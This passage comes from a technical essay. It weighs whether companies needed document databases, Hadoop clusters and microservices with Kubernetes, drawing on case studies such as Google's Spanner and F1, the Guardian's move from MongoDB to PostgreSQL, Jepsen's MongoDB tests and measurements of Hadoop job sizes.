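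Suppose an author who has written 4,000 articles changes her name. In a relational database, each article holds only an author number, and her name appears once in a separate table. The newspaper changes that one row, and joins then supply the new name for every article. In the document version, a program has to change 4,000 documents. If it crashes after 2,500, the site shows both names, and a search for the new one misses 1,500 articles. An editor who opened an article before the change and saves it afterwards may also restore the old name.

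Copying the name can still make sense. If people read the articles a million times a day and an author changes her name once in ten years, the copies save billions of lookups, and updating them takes one afternoon of tedious work. Sometimes the business needs the old value, as when an invoice has to show the customer's address on the day of sale even if the customer has moved since. Some data, such as the lines of an order, belongs inside its parent and isn't duplicated, because each line belongs to only one order.

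A document can also store the author's ID, in which case the application has to look up the name separately. The programmer then has to write every join by hand and get it right.

### Two claims from the marketing

Sellers of document databases did not usually present them as specialised tools with these drawbacks. In *What Goes Around Comes Around... And Around*, a June 2024 survey of database history, Stonebraker and Pavlo identify two marketing messages that appealed to programmers, each a generalisation from something true. One was that SQL and joins are slow, so programmers should fetch records one at a time through a simpler interface. The other was that modern applications do not need full transactions.

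Stonebraker led the research project that became PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source relational database, so he isn't a neutral judge. But Stonebraker and Pavlo concede that the relational databases of the 2000s could not scale for heavy online use, and that simple key-based stores are faster and more predictable at what they do.

Joins are slow mainly when tables are spread over many servers, because each lookup may have to cross a network. On a single server with suitable indexes, finding an article's author takes one more quick lookup. A company whose data fits on one server therefore saves little time by giving up joins, and its programmers usually end up making the same lookups one by one from the application, with a delay each time.

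Most of Bigtable's early applications worked with only single-row changes, which gives some support to the claim about transactions. But those applications belonged to Google's own engineers, who could arrange their data around that limit. Google also continued to collect evidence after 2006 and changed its position.

### Google returns to transactions and SQL

Google presented a new database, Spanner, in 2012. Four of Bigtable's nine authors also worked on it. Corbett, Dean and colleagues (2013), in *Spanner*, say that many projects were happy with Bigtable, but that others consistently complained that it was hard to use for data with a complicated, changing structure and for applications that needed distant copies to stay consistent. Users also frequently complained about the lack of transactions across rows. At least 300 applications at Google, including Gmail and Calendar, had chosen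 an in-between system called Megastore, even though it was relatively slow, because its data was easier to manage and its distant copies stayed consistent.

Spanner began as something like Bigtable and gradually gained tables, general transactions and a query language based on SQL. Corbett and colleagues knew the argument that transactions across machines hurt performance too much, but they thought it better to let programmers overuse transactions and fix the slow ones than to make everyone work around the lack of them.

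Such transactions usually use *two-phase commit*. A coordinator checks whether every machine involved is ready to make its part of the change, and tells them to proceed only if all of them are. If a machine fails after the others have reported that they are ready, they can be left waiting. In Spanner, each participant is a group of servers that hold copies of the same data, and a majority of them is enough to proceed, so losing one server does not normally hold up the rest.

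Spanner also has to order transactions that happen on different continents, even though no two clocks agree exactly. Google fitted its data centres with GPS receivers and atomic clocks, and wrote software that reports the time as a range, usually less than 10 milliseconds wide. Spanner waits until a transaction's timestamp is certain to have passed before finishing it, so any transaction that starts afterwards gets a later timestamp.

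Google's advertising business then moved onto F1, a relational database built on top of Spanner. Shute, Vingralek and colleagues explain in *F1* (2013) why they rejected a NoSQL store. The business kept financial data and could not function without SQL queries. Google also had plenty of experience with eventually consistent systems, and in all of them developers spent significant time writing "extremely complex and error-prone mechanisms" to handle data that might be out of date.

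F1, the advertising database, held more than 100 terabytes and served up to hundreds of thousands of requests a second. It kept copies in five data centres and needed only a majority of three to work, so any two could fail. It was available 99.999 per cent of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. A database that refuses some requests during a network split can evidently still be very reliable if its owner can afford enough data centres and good connections between them.

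Finishing a transaction in F1 took 50 to 150 milliseconds, because distant data centres had to confirm it. At 50 milliseconds each, only 20 transactions a second can change the same row one after another, which would be a problem for a shop that keeps the stock count for a very popular item in a single row. Queries often used ten times as much processor time as similar ones on the old system. The web application was about as fast as before, on average, but only because the engineers had redesigned how their programs fetched data. Their new library for routine work used no joins, and many programmers preferred F1's simple key-based interface to SQL.

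F1 replaced a group of MySQL databases, which are relational, so Google's advertising system had not been running on NoSQL. F1 is therefore evidence that Google considered NoSQL for an important business and rejected it, while Spanner is better evidence that Google changed direction. Neither system supports the general claim that joins are too slow or transactions unnecessary. But F1's engineers did confirm that joins and transactions become slow when the data is stored far apart, so the marketing for NoSQL was right about that.

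### The Guardian leaves MongoDB

Most companies had much less data than Google. The Guardian, a British newspaper, kept about 2.3 million articles and other items in MongoDB, as the permanent record behind the tool its journalists write in. McMahon, Chiorean and colleagues (2018), in *Bye bye Mongo, Hello Postgres*, say that the tool wrote to the database every time a journalist stopped typing, but normally had only a few hundred people using it at once. If 300 people each caused a save every five seconds, the database would receive 60 writes a second. If each item took up 20 kilobytes, all the content would total 46 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

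The Guardian's data suited a document database, since an article is fairly self-contained and has varied contents, but the Guardian did not need MongoDB for scale. Its problems came mainly from running the database.

In July 2015 hot weather knocked out the data centre in the Guardian's basement, and the newspaper's move to Amazon's cloud became urgent. Editorial requirements meant it had to run MongoDB on servers it controlled instead of using the supplier's hosted service. It bought MongoDB's management software, OpsManager, and a support contract, but the team still had to write its own configuration and hundreds of lines of scripts. Two database failures each stopped publication for at least an hour. The supplier's support staff could not help much, and in one case the team relied on a colleague it reached by phone in a desert outside Abu Dhabi.

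Some of these problems came from MongoDB itself. It supplied no tools for setting up the database easily on Amazon's servers, and the promised one-click upgrades did not work because versions differed in how they checked passwords and permissions. Other problems, such as keeping the servers' clocks in step and teaching staff how to manage the database, would come with any cluster that a company runs itself. The team lost at least two months of engineering time a year to this work. Its main complaints did not include lost data or slow queries, and it was not looking for joins.

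The Guardian's first choice of replacement was another NoSQL database, Amazon's DynamoDB. But DynamoDB could not yet encrypt stored data, and after waiting about nine months for that feature, the team gave up and chose PostgreSQL, run by Amazon as a service. PostgreSQL has a column type called JSONB that holds whole JSON documents, so the Guardian could keep its articles in nearly the same form and decide later whether to split them into tables. PostgreSQL was also old and popular, so the team could usually find answers to its questions online.

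The migration took about ten months. MongoDB-specific code had spread through the existing program, so the engineers built a second version for PostgreSQL, ran both side by side and compared their responses. A temporary program that passed requests to both versions caused several short outages. The comparison turned up many subtle bugs, which the engineers fixed before switching MongoDB off in April 2018.

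Clift (2019), in *Re*, a posting to a PostgreSQL mailing list, quotes a later email in which McMahon reported that PostgreSQL had given the Guardian no performance trouble since the migration. The one bad experience was a search for text nested five levels deep in the JSON, in an unindexed field, which McMahon abandoned after 20 minutes. But Amazon had just launched DocumentDB, a hosted service that works like MongoDB. McMahon wrote that the team could not have justified the cost of the migration if it had known DocumentDB was coming, although it was better off on PostgreSQL if that cost was ignored.

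If a hosted copy of MongoDB would have been enough, the Guardian mainly needed somebody else to run the database. In the terms used earlier, it had adopted MongoDB ahead of capability, and because its load was small, it got little in return for the trouble of running a cluster.

### GOV.UK's decision records

GOV.UK, the British government's website, did use DocumentDB but had a different problem with it. Its engineers recorded their reasons for leaving in *publisher* (2024), a decision record for one of the site's publishing tools. They could not run DocumentDB on their own computers, so they developed and tested the tool with real MongoDB but used DocumentDB for the live system.

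DocumentDB and MongoDB are similar but not identical. A bug in updated connecting software passed every test with MongoDB, then made the tool fail in live use. Investigating it distracted the team for more than a few weeks. Some searches also hit a 15-second time limit, though they ran roughly ten times faster with the same data on the engineers' own machines. DocumentDB was choosing a different way to carry them out.

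According to the record, the team left DocumentDB mainly because it wanted its applications on one consistent platform, and fewer and fewer of them used DocumentDB. A lesser reason was that a document database was not a great fit for the tool's data. GOV.UK's *router* record, about the software that directs each request to the right part of the site, gives a similar reason. Most of the platform was on PostgreSQL, and the engineers no longer saw a strong enough case for keeping this data in MongoDB.

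These reasons are modest and probably common. Every extra kind of database needs its own backups, upgrades and experts, so it has to be noticeably better at something to be worth keeping. The move could therefore make sense even if some of GOV.UK's applications had not failed on MongoDB. An organisation with most of its systems on MongoDB could use the same argument to drop PostgreSQL.

### What Jepsen found

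The Guardian and GOV.UK mostly complained about running their databases. Kyle Kingsbury's Jepsen project tests a database by running it on several servers, breaking the connections between them, and checking whether the results match the supplier's documentation.

In *MongoDB 3.4.0-rc3*, an analysis that MongoDB paid for, Kingsbury (2017) found that the database's older method of copying data was inherently unsafe and could lose documents even after a majority of servers had confirmed them. A newer method had bugs that also lost data, but MongoDB fixed them, and the corrected versions passed his tests.

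In MongoDB, one server, the *primary*, accepts writes and passes them to the others. For years, MongoDB by default reported a write as successful once the primary alone had the data (W = 1). If the primary then lost contact with the other servers, they chose a new primary that might never have received the write. MongoDB could later discard data it had already confirmed, which is worse than a stale read.

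MongoDB added transactions covering several documents in 2018 and extended them across groups of servers in 2019. It advertised them as "full ACID transactions". ACID stands for atomicity, consistency, isolation and durability, the properties that transactions traditionally guarantee. Kingsbury (2020), in *MongoDB 4.2.6*, tested this claim on nine servers, without payment. Transactions ignored the safer settings a user had chosen for the whole database and reverted to weak ones. In one run, the test program read a list of seven numbers, but soon afterwards the list was empty and started again from 8. During a 30-second period, confirmed changes to eight documents disappeared.

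Even with the strictest settings, some transactions took effect twice, and one transaction read numbers it had not yet written. MongoDB traced the faults to a bug in how it retried transactions and scheduled a fix.

Kingsbury also found anomalies in about 10 per cent of transactions when nothing had failed, but MongoDB was promising *snapshot isolation*, which allows some anomalies. Under snapshot isolation, each transaction reads the database as it stood at one moment, and two overlapping transactions cannot both change the same record. Suppose a customer has $60 in each of two accounts, and the bank requires that the total not go below zero. Two overlapping transactions each read a total of $120 and withdraw $100, from different accounts. Each withdrawal satisfies the rule on its own, but together they leave a total of minus $80. Relational databases, including PostgreSQL, offer snapshot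 isolation too, so these anomalies are a reason to criticise the phrase "full ACID" more than MongoDB's engineering.

The defaults mattered a great deal because few people changed them. MongoDB's own research, which Kingsbury cites, found that roughly 80 per cent of users of its hosted service kept the default setting for writes and 99.6 per cent kept the one for reads. MongoDB's researchers argued that weaker settings often work in practice, since a change of primary is rare and usually loses little data. That is true for many applications, but a user who has never heard of the setting hasn't decided to accept the loss, and a company may discover only after a failure that it needed a stricter setting.

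MongoDB has since made confirmation by a majority of servers the default for writes, starting with version 5.0, and it runs Jepsen's tests as part of its own testing. Pachot (2025), in *Isolation Level for MongoDB Multi-Document Transactions (Strong Consistency)*, argues that many criticisms still rest on the old Jepsen report and are out of date. *Verifying Transactional Consistency of MongoDB* (2024) describes the transaction methods for three ways of deploying MongoDB and shows that each satisfies a form of snapshot isolation. A correct method can still be implemented incorrectly, as the retry bug showed, but anyone choosing a database today should not treat the 2020 results as a description of the current product.

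### Who still needs NoSQL

Some workloads fit these databases very well. A website that tracks millions of logged-in visitors needs to look up each visitor's details very quickly by a single key, and if it loses a record, it can ask the visitor to log in again. Amazon also used Dynamo for product catalogues, which people read constantly and staff rarely change. Those services read from one copy of the data and wrote to all N copies (R = 1, W = N), which made reads quick and kept every copy current but slowed writes. Google's 800-terabyte table of web pages would not have fitted on one server, however well tuned the SQL.

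An organisation can also have good reasons unrelated to scale for choosing a NoSQL database. A programmer who is still working out what the data looks like may want to store it first and decide on a structure later. Stonebraker and Pavlo acknowledge that a key-value store is quicker to start using than a relational database, but warn that the application may outgrow it and that a relational database leaves more room for growth. This warning doesn't matter for a prototype that will be discarded within a year.

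Customers have stayed with MongoDB. EconoTimes' *MongoDB Raises Fiscal 2027 Outlook as Revenue Grows 24%* (2026) reports revenue of $781.7 million for the quarter that ended in October 2026. Revenue from Atlas, the hosted service, rose 29 per cent, and revenue from self-managed software and other products rose 10 per cent. The company made an operating profit of $34.1 million, after a loss a year earlier. Investors were less pleased, according to Wheatley's *MongoDB beats expectations but its stock tanks on slower growth rate* (2026), but revenue growth of 24 per cent in a year is hard to reconcile with the idea that the technology failed.

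As with cloud spending, growing revenue does not show whether those customers needed the product, because leaving is expensive and bills rise with the amount of data. But the faster growth of the hosted service suggests that many customers like MongoDB well enough when they don't have to run it themselves, which fits the Guardian's experience.

### How the two sides converged

By the end of the 2010s, almost every NoSQL database had added a language like SQL, as Stonebraker and Pavlo recount. DynamoDB and Cassandra both did so, and MongoDB added SQL to Atlas in 2021. Many also added transactions. The NoSQL message changed from avoiding SQL to "Not only SQL", meaning that SQL was fine for some things.

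Relational databases in turn adopted features of document databases. The SQL standard added support for JSON in 2016, so a programmer can store a document of any shape in one column and ordinary values in the others. A newspaper could keep each article as a JSON document and its authors in a separate table, so that if an author changed her name, it would need updating in only one place. Google's F1, named after the genetic term for a first-generation hybrid, already stored structured documents inside relational tables in 2013.

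Stonebraker and Pavlo expect relational and NoSQL databases to become "effectively identical" soon. They may be right about the features a programmer sees, but several NoSQL databases adopted SQL-like languages while keeping their non-relational designs, so a familiar-looking query may be fast on one system and slow or impossible on another. An ordinary PostgreSQL installation still sends all its writes to one server, which is enough for a newspaper with a few hundred journalists but far too little for Google's web crawl.

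The convergence of relational and document databases has made it less risky to start with a relational one, because a company that later wants to store documents can do so without switching databases. It has helped companies that started with a document database less. The Guardian moved to a relational database that could store its documents almost unchanged, but still had to rebuild the program that used them.

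## Hadoop and big-data clusters

A database that spreads its records over many servers can find one customer's record quickly, but some tasks require reading all the data. A search engine, for example, has to read every web page to build an index of which pages contain each word. Google wrote a system called MapReduce for this kind of work in 2003, and Hadoop began as a free copy of it. Many companies then ran Hadoop clusters for much smaller jobs. Researchers recorded how much data those jobs read, so it is easier to measure whether companies needed Hadoop than whether they needed the other technologies.

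### Counting words on many machines

Suppose one server holds the sentence "the cat saw the dog", another holds "the dog ran", and a programmer wants to know how often each word appears. Dean and Ghemawat (2004), in *MapReduce*, use word counting as their first example. The programmer writes two short functions, called "map" and "reduce", and the system does the rest in three steps:

1. *Map*: each server runs the map function on its own text and produces a pair for every word. The first server produces (the, 1), (cat, 1), (saw, 1), (the, 1) and (dog, 1). The second produces (the, 1), (dog, 1) and (ran, 1).
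2. *Shuffle*: the system sends all the pairs for a given word to the same server. Words starting with A to M might go to a third server and the rest to a fourth. Each of these servers sorts its pairs, which brings identical words together.
3. *Reduce*: the reduce function adds up the numbers for each word. The third server gets cat 1 and dog 2, and the fourth gets ran 1, saw 1 and the 3.

Servers doing the map step don't need to communicate with one another, so ten times as many servers can read roughly ten times as much text in the same time. The shuffle is often the slowest part, because it sends data across the network.

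A master program assigns the work and keeps checking that the other machines respond. If a machine stops responding, the master gives its tasks to others. Map tasks that the machine had already finished must also run again, because their results were on its disk. In one test, Google's engineers killed 200 of 1,746 worker processes while they were sorting a terabyte of data, and the job took only 5 per cent longer. The master also starts second copies of the last few tasks in case a slow machine is delaying the job. Without these copies, the same sort took 44 per cent longer.

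### From Google's crawl to Hadoop

Google's collection of crawled web pages took up more than 20 terabytes, and its machines had 2 to 4 gigabytes of memory each. Dean and Ghemawat mention a disk that normally read 30 megabytes a second. At that speed, one disk would need nearly eight days to read the collection, while a thousand disks could read it in about 11 minutes. With so many machines, failures were routine. In a sample of jobs from August 2004, the average job used 157 machines and lost 1.2 workers.

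Google's programmers had been writing separate code for each task to handle these failures. After they moved the search index to MapReduce, one part of the indexing program shrank from about 3,800 lines to 700. MapReduce was a good match for Google on all three questions in this comparison. Google had the problem and the engineers to build the solution.

Yahoo developed Hadoop in 2005 as an open-source version of Google's MapReduce. Its file system, HDFS, was modeled on Google's. HDFS spreads each file over many machines and normally keeps three copies of every piece. Several start-ups, including Cloudera, Hortonworks and MapR, then sold Hadoop software and support to other companies.

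### How much data the jobs read

In Rowstron, Narayanan and colleagues (2012), in *Nobody ever got fired for using Hadoop on a cluster*, researchers at Microsoft gathered job sizes from three companies. Appuswamy, Gkantsidis and colleagues (2013), in *Scale-up vs Scale-out for Hadoop*, added detail on the Microsoft jobs. Separately, Chen, Alspaugh and Katz (2012), in *Design Insights for MapReduce from Diverse Production Workloads*, examined more than two million jobs from Facebook and five of Cloudera's customers. They found the following:

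- At Microsoft, half of 174,000 jobs in one month of 2011 read less than 14 gigabytes, and 80 per cent read less than a terabyte.
- At Yahoo, more than half of jobs read less than 12.5 gigabytes.
- At Facebook, at least 90 per cent of jobs read less than 100 gigabytes.
- Across Facebook and the five Cloudera customers, more than 92 per cent of jobs handled less than 10 gigabytes, counting what they read, shuffled and wrote.

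These numbers vary in quality. The Microsoft jobs ran on an internal system similar to MapReduce, the Yahoo figure is an estimate from the number of map tasks per job, and Rowstron and colleagues read the Facebook figure off another team's graphs. But they all indicate that most jobs were small. At one Cloudera customer with 300 machines, the typical small job read 4.6 kilobytes, about two pages of text.

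Server memory had also grown since 2004. Google's sampled jobs in 2004 read 112 gigabytes on average, far more than one of its machines could hold in memory. By 2012 a buyer could upgrade an ordinary $6,638 server to 192 gigabytes of memory for another $2,640. A job that had needed a cluster in 2004 could therefore fit in one machine's memory eight years later.

### One large server against a cluster

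Rowstron and colleagues tested a program that predicted which advertisements users of Microsoft's Bing search engine would click. They ran it on about 5 gigabytes of data, using both a cluster of 27 servers and a single server with 192 gigabytes of memory. The cluster was less than twice as fast as the single server, and its predictions were less accurate because splitting the calculation between machines required an approximation.

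This program was a poor fit for MapReduce, so the researchers also tried a simple task that suited it ideally. With about 15 gigabytes of data, 20 servers were only three times as fast as one.

Appuswamy and colleagues made a broader comparison, with 11 jobs that included searching logs, sorting and machine learning. They used these machines:

| | One large server | 8 small machines | 16 small machines |
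|---|---|---|---|
| Cores | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| Memory | 512 GB | 96 GB | 192 GB |
| Price | $25,000 | $19,000 | $38,000 |
| Power under load | 877 W | 1,232 W | 2,464 W |

The large server beat the eight machines on nine jobs and came close on the other two. Sixteen machines were faster than the server on six jobs, but they did less work per dollar on all 11. The server also did the most work per watt on every job. When the researchers sorted 10 gigabytes, the shuffle took 67 seconds on eight machines, where the data had to cross the network, and 4 seconds inside the single server.

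The server lost its advantage with larger amounts of data. It did not have enough memory to sort much more than 100 gigabytes, and at that size the 16 machines did 88 per cent as much work per dollar as the server. The limit depends on the job, because sorting has to keep all of its data, while counting words can discard most of it.

The researchers also had to modify Hadoop, because the standard version performed badly on one machine. Their changes made one job four times as fast and another seven times. A company that installed standard Hadoop on a large server in 2012 would have had much worse results, and might reasonably have concluded that it needed a cluster.

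### COST

People who sell or study cluster software often emphasise how well it *scales*, meaning how much faster it gets with more machines. But a slow program can scale perfectly. Suppose a good program takes 100 seconds on one core, and a cluster system takes 800 seconds on one core, 400 on two, 200 on four and 100 on eight. The cluster system runs twice as fast each time the number of cores doubles, but it needs nine cores to beat the good program running on one.

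McSherry, Isard and Murray (2015), in *Scalability! But at what COST?*, measured how many cores a system needs before it beats a competent program running on one. They called this number COST, for "Configuration that Outperforms a Single Thread". They wrote their own single-core programs, ran them on a high-end laptop and compared the times with published results for systems that analyse networks. One task was PageRank, which scores each member of a network by its incoming links, using 5.8 gigabytes of data on who follows whom on Twitter. Another was finding which parts of a network are connected.

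| System | Task | COST |
|---|---|---|
| Naiad, faster version | Connected parts | 10 cores |
| Naiad | PageRank | 16 cores |
| Naiad, slower version | Connected parts | About 100 cores |
| GraphLab | PageRank | 512 cores |
| GraphX | PageRank | Unbounded |

"Unbounded" means that GraphX did not beat the laptop at any size for which its developers had published results.

These values depend on how good the single-core program is. GraphLab took 249 seconds for 20 rounds of PageRank on 128 cores. The simplest laptop program took 300 seconds, but a version that kept the data in memory and read it in a better order took 110. The choice of method mattered even more for finding the connected parts of a graph. GraphLab used a method that is easy to spread over machines and took 242 seconds on 128 cores. A method less suited to that took 15 seconds on the laptop.

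McSherry and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons are not always fair. A system with a high COST may be more secure, keep running when a machine fails, or work with software a company already uses. Their data also fitted on a laptop, and network analysis is harder to divide among machines than counting words, so the COST values do not carry over to every Hadoop job. But the comparisons show that good scaling is not evidence of speed, and a buyer could easily have confused the two.

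### Do a few large jobs justify the cluster?

Median job size is a poor guide to the largest jobs. If a company runs 99 jobs that read 10 gigabytes each and one that reads 100 terabytes, its median job reads 10 gigabytes, but the large job accounts for 99 per cent of the data. The company may have bought the cluster for that one job and then used it for the small ones because it was already available.

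Some companies did have jobs like this. One Cloudera customer in Chen and colleagues' study ran 21,030 jobs in a month on 700 machines. Seven of those jobs read about 220 terabytes each, and together they read more than ten times as much as the 19,975 jobs in the group of smallest jobs. Judging by the reported processing time, one of the seven would have kept a 32-core server busy for about 24 days, but the cluster finished it in just over five hours. Rowstron and colleagues agree that a Hadoop cluster is the right choice for jobs that read many terabytes.

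Another customer, with fewer than 100 machines, had less need for a cluster. The 31 jobs that read the most data in the month studied each read about 1.2 terabytes. By the same calculation, a 32-core server would need about four hours for each job, compared with two and a half hours on the cluster. Since the company ran only about one of these jobs a day, a single large server could probably have kept up.

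A company may also need many machines just to store its data. AIwire's *Hadoop Finds Its Place In The Enterprise* (2014) reports that cluster size depended largely on the disk capacity of each server. A firm with hundreds of terabytes of records needed many disks even if each job read little of the data. However, Chen and colleagues found that 90 per cent of jobs used small files that made up at most 16 per cent of the stored data, so most jobs could have run on a copy of a small part of the data.

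The number of jobs matters too. Facebook ran nearly 1.2 million in a month and a half of 2010, or about 18 a minute, which is far too many for one server. But a company with many small jobs can run each job on a single server, so it doesn't need software that splits a job between servers. Facebook's growth was also a good argument for such software, since the amount of data its jobs typically read rose more than a thousandfold in a year, which few other companies could expect.

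The Cloudera customers in this study were paying for Hadoop and using it for important business processes. Companies whose clusters sat mostly idle are less likely to appear in such a sample, so the sample probably overstates how often a cluster was worth having.

### The 2009 comparison with databases

A company with too much data for one server could still use a *parallel database* instead of Hadoop. These databases, which spread relational tables over many machines and are queried in SQL, had been on sale for nearly 20 years. For *A Comparison of Approaches to Large-Scale Data Analysis* (2009), Pavlo, Paulson and colleagues ran the same tasks on Hadoop and two parallel databases, using 100 machines. The databases were 3.1 to 6.5 times as fast as Hadoop over a range of tasks.

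The gap was largest when a task joined two tables to find the visitors who had brought in the most advertising revenue during one week. Hadoop spent about 24 minutes on the first stage alone, because it had to read every recorded visit and work out where each field began and ended. The databases had sorted the visits by date and separated the fields when they loaded the data, so they could go straight to the right week and finished in under a minute and a half.

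That preparation took time, and Hadoop loaded data up to three times as fast as one database and almost 20 times as fast as the other. If Hadoop needed one hour to load some data and 30 minutes to answer each question, while a database needed five hours to load it and 6 minutes per question, the database would catch up after ten questions. A database therefore suits a company that keeps asking about the same sales records, while Hadoop suits someone who will read a set of web pages once and then discard them.

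Hadoop was also easier to install than parallel databases and, unlike most of them, could recover if a machine failed mid-job. But a database that finishes sooner on fewer machines is less likely to have a failure during a job. Pavlo and colleagues pointed out that eBay kept about 2.4 petabytes in a parallel database on only 72 machines, and doubted that many MapReduce users needed a thousand machines.

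Michael Stonebraker, one of the researchers, had co-founded the company behind Vertica, the faster of the two databases. The results favour Hadoop on enough points to suggest a fair test, but the choice of tasks still mattered. A Hadoop user posting as JG (2009) objected that their own work with Hadoop included crawling the web and analysing human language, which the databases might not have been able to do at all.

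Dean and Ghemawat replied for Google in January 2010 with a magazine article, *MapReduce*. They argued that MapReduce can read data from many kinds of storage without first loading it into a database, and that its handling of failures is valuable in large jobs. They also said it does not have to scan all of its input or use slow text files. Some of the faults the comparison found were therefore faults of Hadoop in 2009, which better engineering could fix. By the time of the reply, Google's programmers had written more than 10,000 different MapReduce programs.

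Looking back in 2024, Stonebraker and Pavlo wrote that a reader of both sides could reasonably conclude that each kind of system had a place.

### The fall of Hadoop

According to Stonebraker and Pavlo, the market for Hadoop collapsed during the 2010s. Many companies spent heavily on clusters and then found little interest in using them. Programmers had trouble fitting their work into map and reduce steps, and many preferred to write queries in a language like SQL. Facebook built Hive to translate such queries into Hadoop jobs, and later built Presto to replace it.

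Cloudera, Hortonworks and MapR no longer had a product they could keep selling. Cloudera and MapR each built a new SQL system that read files directly from HDFS without using Hadoop's version of MapReduce. Cloudera also began using the name "Hadoop" for its whole software collection, so a company could be a Hadoop customer and hardly use MapReduce.

Google also gave up MapReduce, but for a different reason. MapReduce works in batches, and Google now wanted to update its record of the web continuously. Eight months after its engineers defended the system in print, Google announced that it was moving its web crawl to Bigtable. In 2014 the company said it no longer used MapReduce at all.

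Google's departure from MapReduce does not suggest that it had adopted the system too early. It had used MapReduce for years before its needs changed, and it still processed an enormous amount of data on clusters. Many of the companies that copied Google never had its original need. Stonebraker and Pavlo opposed Hadoop in the 2009 dispute, so they have some reason to tell the story as a defeat, but the job sizes that other researchers measured fit their account.

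### What survived

Several of MapReduce's ideas outlived it. Stonebraker and Pavlo say that modern distributed databases adopted parts of its approach to adding machines and recovering from failures. A company that runs a six-hour query on hundreds of servers can now expect the query to continue if one of them fails, rather than having to start it again.

MapReduce also helped to revive the separation of storage from computing. In a typical Hadoop cluster, the same machines stored and processed the data, so a company that ran out of disk space had to buy more processors too. If the data sits in a shared store instead, the company can keep 500 terabytes there all year and rent 50 servers for the one afternoon a month when it needs them. An old application copied unchanged to the cloud could not use this elasticity.

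Separate storage led to open file formats, which programs from different suppliers can read. A company that keeps its records in such a format can try a new analysis tool without first copying the records into it. HDFS has done less well, because companies have found better places to keep their files.

Spark and Flink, two newer systems for processing data on clusters, started as improved versions of MapReduce and later added SQL. Spark made cluster computing more convenient, but its users still have to ask whether they need a cluster. In McSherry and colleagues' comparison, Spark took 857 seconds on 128 cores to run a PageRank calculation that the simplest laptop program finished in 300 seconds.

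## Microservices and Kubernetes

In the 2010s many companies began replacing one large program with dozens of small ones, called *microservices*, that communicate over a network. Kubernetes automates the work of choosing which machine runs each program and restarting programs that crash. Suppliers often promoted microservices and Kubernetes together, but a company can use either without the other.

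### From function calls to network calls

An online shop may start as a single program, or *monolith*, with code for orders, payments and stock. When a customer checks out, the order code calls a function in the payment code. Both are in the same program, so the call itself takes far less than a millisecond, and the order code receives the outcome unless the whole program crashes. If payments become a separate service, the order code has to send a message across the network and wait for a reply.

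The main benefit of microservices is that teams can work independently. In an online shop built as a monolith, everyone's changes go out together, so a bug in the stock code can hold up an urgent fix to payments. With separate services, the payments team can release five times a day without asking anyone, provided it doesn't change the messages that other services rely on. This may save a shop with 30 teams a lot of waiting, but it saves a shop with one team very little. Separate services also mean that a crash in the stock service need not stop payments, and that the shop can give more machines to whichever service is busiest.

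Older systems such as CORBA and Java RMI were meant to make a call to another machine look like a local one. The Rutgers University notes point out that this hid differences in speed, failure, security and versions, and the same differences exist with microservices.

Microservices add delay because they call each other over a network. If a network call takes one millisecond and a page needs 40 calls one after another, the customer waits 40 milliseconds for the network alone. If one call in a hundred is slow and a page calls 20 services once each, about 18 per cent of pages will include at least one slow call (1 − 0.99²⁰).

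Failures are harder to handle with microservices than in a single program. Suppose the order service sends the payment service a request to charge a customer $50 and gets no reply for two seconds. The payment service may have crashed before charging the card, or charged it and then lost the connection. Sending the request again could charge the customer twice, and giving up could lose an order the customer has paid for. Programmers usually give each charge a unique number so that the payment service can detect a repeated request. This works well, but they have to write and test it for every call of this kind.

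If each service has its own database, the shop can also no longer reduce the stock and record the order in one ordinary transaction. Its programmers then have to handle half-finished orders themselves, much as Google's programmers did on databases without general transactions. Finding a bug takes longer too. A monolith that crashes can usually print the chain of function calls that led to the error, whereas the evidence about a failed microservice request may be in the logs of ten programs on ten machines.

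Some of the promised benefits of microservices did not require splitting a program into networked services. The security company Rapid7 (2016) warned against splitting a program just to get cleaner code, because programmers can draw the same boundaries inside one program. They have to respect those boundaries voluntarily, though, which is easier in a small team than in a large company.

### How Kubernetes works

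An administrator does not normally tell Kubernetes to start a certain program on a certain machine. They write down the result they want, such as three copies of the payment service, each with one processor core and 2 gigabytes of memory. Burns, Grant and colleagues (2016), in *Borg, Omega, and Kubernetes*, explain that Kubernetes stores this *desired state* separately from the state it observes, and that small programs called *controllers* keep comparing the two. If a machine fails and takes one copy of the payment service with it, the following happens:

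1. A controller counts the running copies, finds two instead of three, and asks for another.
2. The *scheduler* looks for a machine with at least one core and 2 gigabytes that no other container has reserved.
3. An agent on the chosen machine starts the container and reports that it is running.
4. The controller counts again, finds three, and does nothing until the number changes.

The controller checks the current state each time it acts and keeps no list of completed steps. If it crashes halfway through, its replacement can count the copies and carry on. Other tools can use the same mechanism. To handle a busy evening, an automatic scaling program only has to change the desired number of copies from three to five.

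Controllers identify the copies they manage by *labels* that users attach to them. Burns and colleagues describe how engineers can use these labels to investigate a misbehaving copy. If an engineer removes the copy's label, Kubernetes stops sending it customer requests and starts a replacement. The faulty copy keeps running, so the engineer can examine it.

The Kubernetes scheduler places containers according to how much capacity is already reserved on each machine, even if that capacity is unused. For example, two machines might have four cores each. Containers on the first have reserved 3.5 cores but are using only half a core, while those on the second have reserved 2 cores and are using nearly all of that. A new container that requests one core will go to the second machine, although the first is almost idle.

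Kubernetes can also check regularly whether a program still responds, and restart it if it doesn't. This is very helpful for a program that freezes once a week, but it can't fix one that crashes every time it starts. Automatic restarts may also hide a slow memory leak for months, because nobody sees an outage.

### Google's problems and a small company's

Kubernetes grew out of Google's experience with Borg, its cluster manager. Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues (2015) report in *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* that a typical *cell*, a group of machines managed by Borg, had about 10,000 machines, and that thousands of people shared most cells. If each machine fails once every three years, about nine fail every day, so restarting programs by hand would be impractical. A company with five equally reliable machines would have a failure about once every seven months.

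Google also saved a lot of money by running different kinds of work on the same machines. Gmail and web search reserve spare capacity for spikes in traffic, and Borg lets less urgent jobs use it until it is needed. In simulations based on 15 real cells, Verma and colleagues found that separating the two kinds of work would take 20 to 30 per cent more machines in the median cell. That is 2,000 to 3,000 extra machines for a cell that needs 10,000. A ten-person company with five servers would save about one server. If a server costs $2,000 a year, the company would save less per year than a week of a well-paid engineer's time costs.

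Several of Borg's other problems hardly exist at that size. Borg has priorities and quotas because thousands of users compete for machines, but ten colleagues can agree on who uses which machines by talking. Borg's scheduler could place a whole cell's work in a few hundred seconds with shortcuts, but without them it had not finished after three days. A person could work out a reasonable arrangement for five servers on paper.

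Borg also let each member of Google's operations staff manage tens of thousands of machines, though dozens of engineers had built and maintained it. The Rockefeller archive had two or three people for a cluster with two worker machines.

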